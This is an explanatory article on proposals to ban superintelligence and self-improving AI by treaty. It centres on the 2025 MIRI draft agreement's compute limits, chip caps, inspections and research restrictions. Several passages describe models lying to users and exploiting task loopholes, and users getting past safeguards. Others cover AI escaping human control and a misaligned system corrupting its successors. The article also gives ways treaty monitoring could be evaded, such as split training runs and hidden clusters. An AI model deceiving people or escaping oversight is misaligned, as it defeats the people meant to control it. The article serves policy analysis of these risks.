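# Proposals to ban superintelligence and self-improving AI by treaty or law

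## What do these proposals ask for, and why did they appear?

Since 2023, advocacy groups and researchers have proposed that governments forbid anyone to build superintelligence, or to build AI that improves AI. Superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI) means AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some of the proposals are public statements of a sentence or two, others are long policy plans, and a few are complete draft treaties with definitions, inspectors and a governing council. A signature on a public statement shows only that the signer wants a ban. Writing a text that could work as law and enforcing it are separate problems.

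Most of the detailed proposals would limit the computation used for AI, so they are hard to understand without knowing roughly how developers produce a model.

### How developers build and measure AI models

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure made up of billions or trillions of numbers called weights or parameters. A computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the network's score on some task (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). The computation that sets or changes the weights is called a training run.

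The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text, images or sound, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months to process. In post-training, they refine the resulting general model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or correct solutions to mathematical problems. Inference is running the trained model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

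Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip in AI data centres, can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at full speed throughout, one H100 would need almost 130 years for that training run, and 10,000 would need about five days.

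*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models by training computation. More computation has tended to produce more capable models. Computation also appeals to people who draft bans because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which inspectors could find and count more easily than ideas or code. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk". The treaty proposals in the review generally set their first threshold lower, some as low as 10²¹ FLOP.

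Any fixed limit on computation becomes less effective over time because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Developers who trained a model at the limit some years from now would get a more capable one than they could today. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers whose work the review covers, would revise the limits as often as every couple of months. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers have also begun to get more of their gains from post-training and longer inference. Researchers disagree about whether a limit should count those too.

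### AI that builds AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design an even better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process of AI building better AI, which in turn builds even better AI, is now called recursive self-improvement.

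Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts as AI self-improvement both a program rewriting itself and one system building an entirely new one, even when humans still do almost all the work. By that broad definition, self-improvement has already begun, since developers use AI to help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. Proposals for a ban mostly concern self-improvement in which humans no longer take part.

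### The argument for a ban

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, give one of the fullest versions of the argument, which starts from AI companies' stated goals. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, opens by noting that many leading companies say they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. According to Aguirre, the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence.

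Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system reliably. An automated process sets a model's weights, so engineers cannot directly give it a goal or be certain how it would act in situations unlike its training. Researchers call the task of making AI pursue what humans intend *alignment*. To show that it remains unsolved, Scher and colleagues point to failures that ought to be easier to fix. Despite developers' best efforts, users can word requests to get past a model's safeguards, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in tasks. The MIRI researchers argue that success is far from guaranteed, and that this is enough to justify the policy without proof that alignment will fail.

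Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to notice trouble. Scher and colleagues think that if AI systems took over AI research, substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. Ord adds that capabilities would probably speed up relative to safety research and society's ability to respond. Each release would be a bigger jump than the one before, leaving no chance to learn from the mishaps of moderately powerful systems. A single badly aligned system could also deliberately corrupt all its successors.

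The MIRI researchers also think that humanity would probably survive the wars, cyberattacks or economic upheavals that AI tools might help cause, but could not reverse a loss of power to AI, which might lead to extinction even if no system aimed at it. Where that loss began would make little difference, so a halt by the cautious alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

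Supporters therefore conclude that no one, anywhere, should build superintelligence until this changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues make an argument that does not require certainty. They say that even a 10 per cent chance of this would be unacceptable by the standards that governments apply to nuclear power. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

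### Which premises people dispute

One dispute is about urgency. In a remark TIME published in November 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate over extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". The comparison is less apt now that AI agents complete many software tasks with little supervision, but that alone does not show how far off superintelligence is. The *International AI Safety Report*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

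Specialists also disagree about the risks and timing of recursive self-improvement, and about whether it is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that self-improvement is less likely than people generally assume, because a system able to improve itself would have much the same reasons as humans to fear the more capable system that resulted.

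Ord takes the danger seriously but doubts its most extreme form. A common way to model the feedback loop is the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which in reality means only that the model stops applying before then. Ord shows that capability can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, and that it becomes infinite only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Most of the case for a ban doesn't depend on how extreme an explosion could be, because a loop that only doubled or tripled the pace of progress would also leave less time to respond.

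Other people accept the danger but prefer a different remedy, such as government licensing, a joint international project, or a race to build the technology before a rival does. The MIRI researchers concede that under their own proposal the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

### From a six-month pause to draft treaties

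After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, governments responded with summits, safety institutes and statements of principle. Scholefield and colleagues trace the treaty proposals to researchers who found this response inadequate because much of it relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Those researchers wanted agreements between states because the chip supply chain is global, harm from AI can cross borders, and competing states may neglect safety.

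The first prominent demand was more modest. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories could not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories could continue work on existing systems during the pause.

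The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, a measure the treaty drafts later adopted. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter called for a "verifiable" pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This answer does not work for a ban that lasts for years, so the later proposals turn to treaties.

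On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement doesn't commit anyone to a pause or any other policy, which is probably partly why the heads of competing AI companies could sign it.

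Draft treaties followed in the same year. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which would cap training computation worldwide. Tolga Bilge drafted a *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, which would reserve the largest permitted models for a joint international laboratory. In 2024 Miotti, the director of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote *A Narrow Path* with Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It is a policy plan for preventing superintelligence in stages. That November Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, another non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a TIME article. The research paper by Scholefield and colleagues developed the idea in March 2025.

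Four more documents appeared in 2025:

- **March:** *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the head of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre proposes hard caps on computation for both training and running AI.
- **September:** *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its writers present as an illustration, adding that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.
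- **October:** the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition, whose release Bloomberg Law, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), reported on the 22nd.
- **November:** the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues, a research report containing a full treaty text with commentary.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others complained that the petition lacked details on how to carry out a ban, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The same objection applies to every short statement of this kind. Others, including the blogger Scott Alexander, answered that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

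### Four different demands

A *pause of fixed length* starts immediately and ends on a set date, whether or not anything has become safer by then. The 2023 letter is the main example, although six months was its minimum. The Future of Life Institute expected the coordination it hoped for to take longer than six months.

Under a *halt triggered by evidence*, training could continue after the treaty was signed. In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, states would agree in advance to halt potentially unsafe training, but only if AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten would leave that judgement to public AI safety institutes.

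A *prohibition until conditions are met* starts at once and has no end date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in force until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Aguirre also accepts that more powerful systems could come later, once scientists understand them and humanity as a whole has decided to build them.

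A triggered halt and a prohibition differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. A triggered halt lets development continue unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while a prohibition keeps it stopped unless someone shows that it is safe. Current tests cannot conclusively show either, so whichever side has the burden of proof will tend to lose. Scholefield and colleagues report that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and that a model that shows a dangerous ability in a test is not necessarily dangerous in practice.

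Hardly any of these documents contains a *permanent ban*, one that would never lapse whatever researchers discovered. Bilge's 2023 draft comes closest, with a prohibition that Scholefield and colleagues summarize as unconditional above an upper limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first article of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would forbid superintelligence "by any means" and has no expiry date, but the preamble limits the aim to preventing its creation "under present conditions". A conditional prohibition can still become permanent in practice if nobody can declare its conditions met, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* does not assign that decision to anyone.

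## How would the most detailed draft treaty limit AI training?

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft, the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, would set two worldwide thresholds for the computation used to train AI. Developers who used more than 10²¹ FLOP would have to follow safety regulations, which might require outside audits and risk assessments. States would forbid any AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation these took to build.

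The ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would cover possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing systems. Taken literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as estimated by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development.

Miotti and Wasil left most of the enforcement to later negotiations. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips, test emergency plans for stopping a training run, and negotiate over an international agency that would verify compliance and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Any two countries could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, and a member could leave with six months' notice.

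In their November 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues at MIRI keep the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but explain in far more detail how governments could check that nobody exceeds it. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

### Limits on training runs

Under the MIRI agreement, training runs include fine-tuning a finished model and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Writing a better prompt does not count, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. The rules depend on the size of the run:

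| Computation in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The separate limit on post-training mainly concerns models trained before the agreement took effect, many of them with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many such models, so governments could not stop people from running them. Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications. Under the agreement, any further training of an older model would count as post-training.

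The draft treaty does not specify whether inspectors would add up successive runs on the same model. If they don't, a developer could split a large job into runs below 10²² FLOP and would not have to report any of them.

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would send a report to a technical body that the agreement sets up. The report would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The body's staff could examine the data under supervision but could not take it away. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, which would support the agreement's separate restrictions on AI research.

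During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. It could also test the finished model. If models trained with the same amount of computation became more capable over time, that would suggest that methods were improving despite the research restrictions and that the limits should be lowered. In urgent cases the head of the technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

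### How the ceiling compares with existing models

Developers had already trained models with well over 10²⁴ FLOP when the MIRI researchers proposed that ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. They also estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025.

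The largest models exceed the ceiling by much more. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. Under the treaty, Meta could have trained the smallest model in its Llama 3 family, at roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, with inspectors' approval.

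Nobody appears to have published a count of models above 10²⁴ FLOP for 2026, but counts at other thresholds give an idea of the growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling. It also projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, by the start of 2027.

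Scher and colleagues limit the amount of computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, though they would rather limit those abilities directly. It is also unknown how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a level they expected to be safe with the methods of 2025, with some margin for better methods.

Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and verification studies. Of the four that set a numerical ceiling, MIRI's is the lowest. A plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10²⁷. Even Grok 4's training run would have fit under the 10²⁷ ceiling. Under MIRI's, companies could keep running their existing models, but nobody could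 train a new general model on anything close to the same scale.

### Why the chip limit is 16

The MIRI agreement also caps the computing capacity that anyone may keep outside monitored facilities at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Without this cap, inspectors could not enforce the limit on training, because people could keep thousands of AI chips out of sight.

The limit applies to chips that are in the same place or that work together over a network. It also applies to chips in separate servers if the connections between the servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. It would affect some universities, since a well-funded university laboratory has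 a cluster of roughly this size, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly by working out how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the training limits. They assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8), which take less time to process than the more precise 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI gives an H100's top speed as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in this format. Chips in a real training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes that they reach half their top speed:

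16 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could reach the training level that requires approval in about a week, but would need two years of continuous running to reach the prohibited level. If the chip limit were 1,600, a prohibited run would take only a week. The treaty's lower limit makes such a run impractically slow outside large, monitored facilities.

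The agreement would count either the operations the chips performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher, so using 8-bit numbers would not help a developer stay under the training limits.

The chip limit protects less well against people modifying older models. By the same calculation, someone with a legal, undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could download an existing model and exceed the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP after 73 days.

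Larger clusters would reach the limits much sooner. The table below shows how long clusters of several sizes would take, and the date by which the MIRI researchers would want each size monitored. It also applies the same calculation to a training run as large as Grok 4's.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
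| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 58 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years | Year 2 |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in under two weeks, but it would need 16 years to match the largest known training run, unless better methods made such a large run unnecessary. Exceeding the limit is therefore much easier than catching up with the most advanced models, let alone building superintelligence, so a low limit gives other countries some time to discover a violation before it becomes dangerous.

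### Finding and gathering existing chips

Article V of the agreement would give each member state 120 days to locate all clusters above the limit, place them in declared facilities, and submit a register of the chips. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The state would update it at least every 90 days.

The timetable in the table above is slower. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention a staged approach as an alternative to the single deadline, and in an appendix they describe one that allows up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. The extra time matters because 100 chips can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months.

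Companies would still own their chips. Most large data centres could stay where they were once inspectors had installed cameras and other equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Anyone transferring chips from these facilities would need approval, and the government would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, so owners could not write them off and repair them later.

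Governments could look for unreported chips by comparing owners' declarations with the sales records of chip makers and server companies, interviewing technicians who build data centres, and posing as buyers or sellers on the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would not be enough.

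Foreign inspectors would check that a government had not itself hidden chips. They could review samples of the sales records and visit places that use unusually large amounts of power, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, to make sure nobody had converted them into data centres. Inspectors would also go to the largest data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

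### Tracking new chips

Gathering the existing chips would achieve little if factories could still supply secret data centres, so inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly until it was installed in a declared facility. They would also monitor production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

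This looks feasible because few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could currently make frontier AI chips in a secret factory, because it would have to be too large and complex. Scher and colleagues point out that China complicates this by developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

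Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, had shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. That would be enough for 125,000 clusters, each equivalent to 16 H100s. Inspectors would probably find it easier to track shipments from a few factories than to search for the chips afterwards.

The agreement would normally let members sell AI chips to each other. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and then leave. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or equipment to non-parties, although non-parties could still rent time on monitored chips over the internet. The two countries could also limit the world's yearly production of AI chips so that no country could stockpile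 them for a breakout.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors in a declared facility would need to distinguish inference, which the agreement permits, from large-scale training, which it prohibits. Article VII lists several methods that they could combine:

- Tamper-proof cameras and inspectors on site would show whether anyone had moved chips or changed their connections.
- Instruments outside the chips would measure power use, heat and network traffic.
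- Operators would declare what programs they had run, and inspectors would run some of them again to check that the declarations were true.
- Controls built into the chips could report on their activity or allow the leading countries to disable them remotely.

Much of the other research on verification recommends similar combinations of methods. A 2025 study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposes six layers of verification and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, also includes inspectors, cameras, measurements on and off the chip, and repeated workloads. Of the eight proposals and studies they compared, only the MIRI agreement also calls for governments to gather the chips in monitored facilities.

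Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between chips, which is the amount of data the chips can exchange each second. When many chips train one model, they must repeatedly share the changes each has calculated for the model's weights. Answering users' questions requires much less communication. With 2025 methods, chips on slow connections could therefore still run existing models but could not work together effectively on a large training run. Better methods for training over slow connections would make this limit less useful, so the MIRI agreement also restricts research on such methods.

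Controls built into chips might eventually allow inspectors to work remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers would need two to five years to develop controls that a capable state could not secretly defeat, and they had seen little progress by 2025. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors in the facilities until such controls exist. If inspectors could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

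Koopmanschap and Barten note that switching off the power is a reliable last resort once the chips are in known locations. But it would also stop permitted work. Good verification methods would make shutdowns less common and the agreement easier for governments to accept.

Military and intelligence data centres would be harder to monitor because few governments would let foreign inspectors examine them freely. At these sites, the MIRI agreement would use more automated checks and allow less physical access. The proposal acknowledges that other members might see this as unfair.

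Scher and colleagues are less confident about monitoring inference. Verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. As of August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a serious problem. They warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved, and might become impossible.

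That judgement is partly out of date because developers now routinely use AI in their own research. Operators are also running many more AI agents. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The agreement's training limits do not restrict how much operators use existing models, so if governments signed it today, inspectors would have to monitor inference more closely than its drafters expected.

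### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections

A government could cheat by keeping some of its chips out of the declared facilities. Article X is meant to help other countries discover this, partly through whistleblowers. Members would have to protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who reported violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements that prevented such reports would have no legal force. A secret data centre needs researchers, builders and maintenance staff, and some of them might report it because they share the fears that led to the treaty. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but noted that governments might regard this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

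A member with credible evidence about a suspicious site could request a short-notice "challenge inspection". Once the leading countries had approved the request, the government concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting country and the inspected country would both have to accept the members of the team. No member would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year unless the leading countries changed the limit.

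The approval rule is a weakness because the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection. The draft does not require either country to abstain when the suspicious site is its own, so each could block inspections on its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but it would not reveal what was in the building. The MIRI researchers expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services as well, and the agreement would give both governments all the information that the technical body collected.

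### How small a cluster could stay hidden?

The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could find every cluster above their limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and they say the limit would probably be challenging to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Even so, they think governments might one day have to lower the limit to 8.

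Koopmanschap and Barten reach similar conclusions from the physical signs of data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or other large water-cooled equipment, which is conspicuous because the chips themselves fit into a fairly small building. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

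The best direct evidence comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is too few to establish a precise size limit for detection. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

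Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to plausibly check. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. With at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, inspectors could follow up specific leads but not search all these buildings.

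The smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the biggest cluster that the MIRI agreement would leave unmonitored. To find clusters between those sizes, governments would depend mainly on sales records, informants and their own police.

Records could considerably narrow the search for a secret cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A secret cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, and only if one owner had collected all the missing ones. A more realistic concern is a government that deliberately conceals a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could completely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or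 even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be far more serious than one of 100, because the owner of the larger cluster could repeat the largest known training run in about two months, by the calculation above. Governments that signed such an agreement would therefore gain more from making sure there were no very large secret sites than from finding every cluster of 20 chips, at least while dangerous models still needed enormous amounts of computing power.

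That condition may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods to reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities, and more efficient hardware to fit the same capacity into smaller buildings. They also expect new training techniques to make use of scattered chips and consumer graphics cards, which their analysis leaves out. To slow these changes, the MIRI agreement would restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the agreement as a model for studying how governments could check that researchers were complying.

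## Can a treaty ban research on better AI methods?

How long the MIRI agreement's limits on computation would stay useful without a research ban depends on how quickly methods improve. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Suppose that a capability needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, exactly the treaty's ceiling. It will need 10²² FLOP, a hundredth as much, after t years, where:

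3ᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

A training run of that size would need no report or approval, and the largest legal unmonitored cluster could finish it in about a week. Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year, but if the trend continued they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong even if they could.

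Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Another such jump might give inspectors little warning. The MIRI researchers also worry that some approaches other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might need far less computation.

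### How fast do methods improve?

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, and only up to 2023. Most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several of them and gives a guess of a tenfold fall each year once post-training is included. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, and its main method gives a sixfold fall each year. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, calculated 16-fold or 60-fold from models released between 2023 and 2025, depending on how he averaged the data. His overall best guess is 20-fold.

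The table repeats the calculation with these rates and shows how long it would be before a model as capable as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, could be trained under the treaty's ceiling.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
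| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

All these rates are very uncertain. Scher's 80 per cent interval runs from twofold to 200-fold. He fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and at one level the line implied that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold in a year. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models look more efficient than they are, partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks and let them compute for longer before answering.

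The highest figures also measure how quickly others catch up with an existing capability. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. This can copy an ability with little compute, but it does not by itself produce a greater one. The higher rates are therefore a better guide to how soon today's abilities would spread to small clusters than to how soon anyone could build superintelligence under the ceiling.

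Earlier work estimated that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By removing important innovations from small models one by one, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and less than a hundredfold gain after adding innovations that other researchers had measured. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more as training runs grow. If so, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress even without a research ban.

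A limit on computation probably would not stop progress in AI methods, however. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP. Both figures are below MIRI's ceiling, so that ceiling would not have prevented the gains they describe. They also left out post-training and did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of recent progress. Even at the lowest rate of progress in the table, a limit on computation alone would become much less effective within a decade.

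### What the agreement would forbid

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation it needs;
- methods of training across scattered computers that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, or that are designed to evade the training limits;
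- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The restrictions on chip research exist because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. Such chips also make computation cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, in addition to the gains from better methods.

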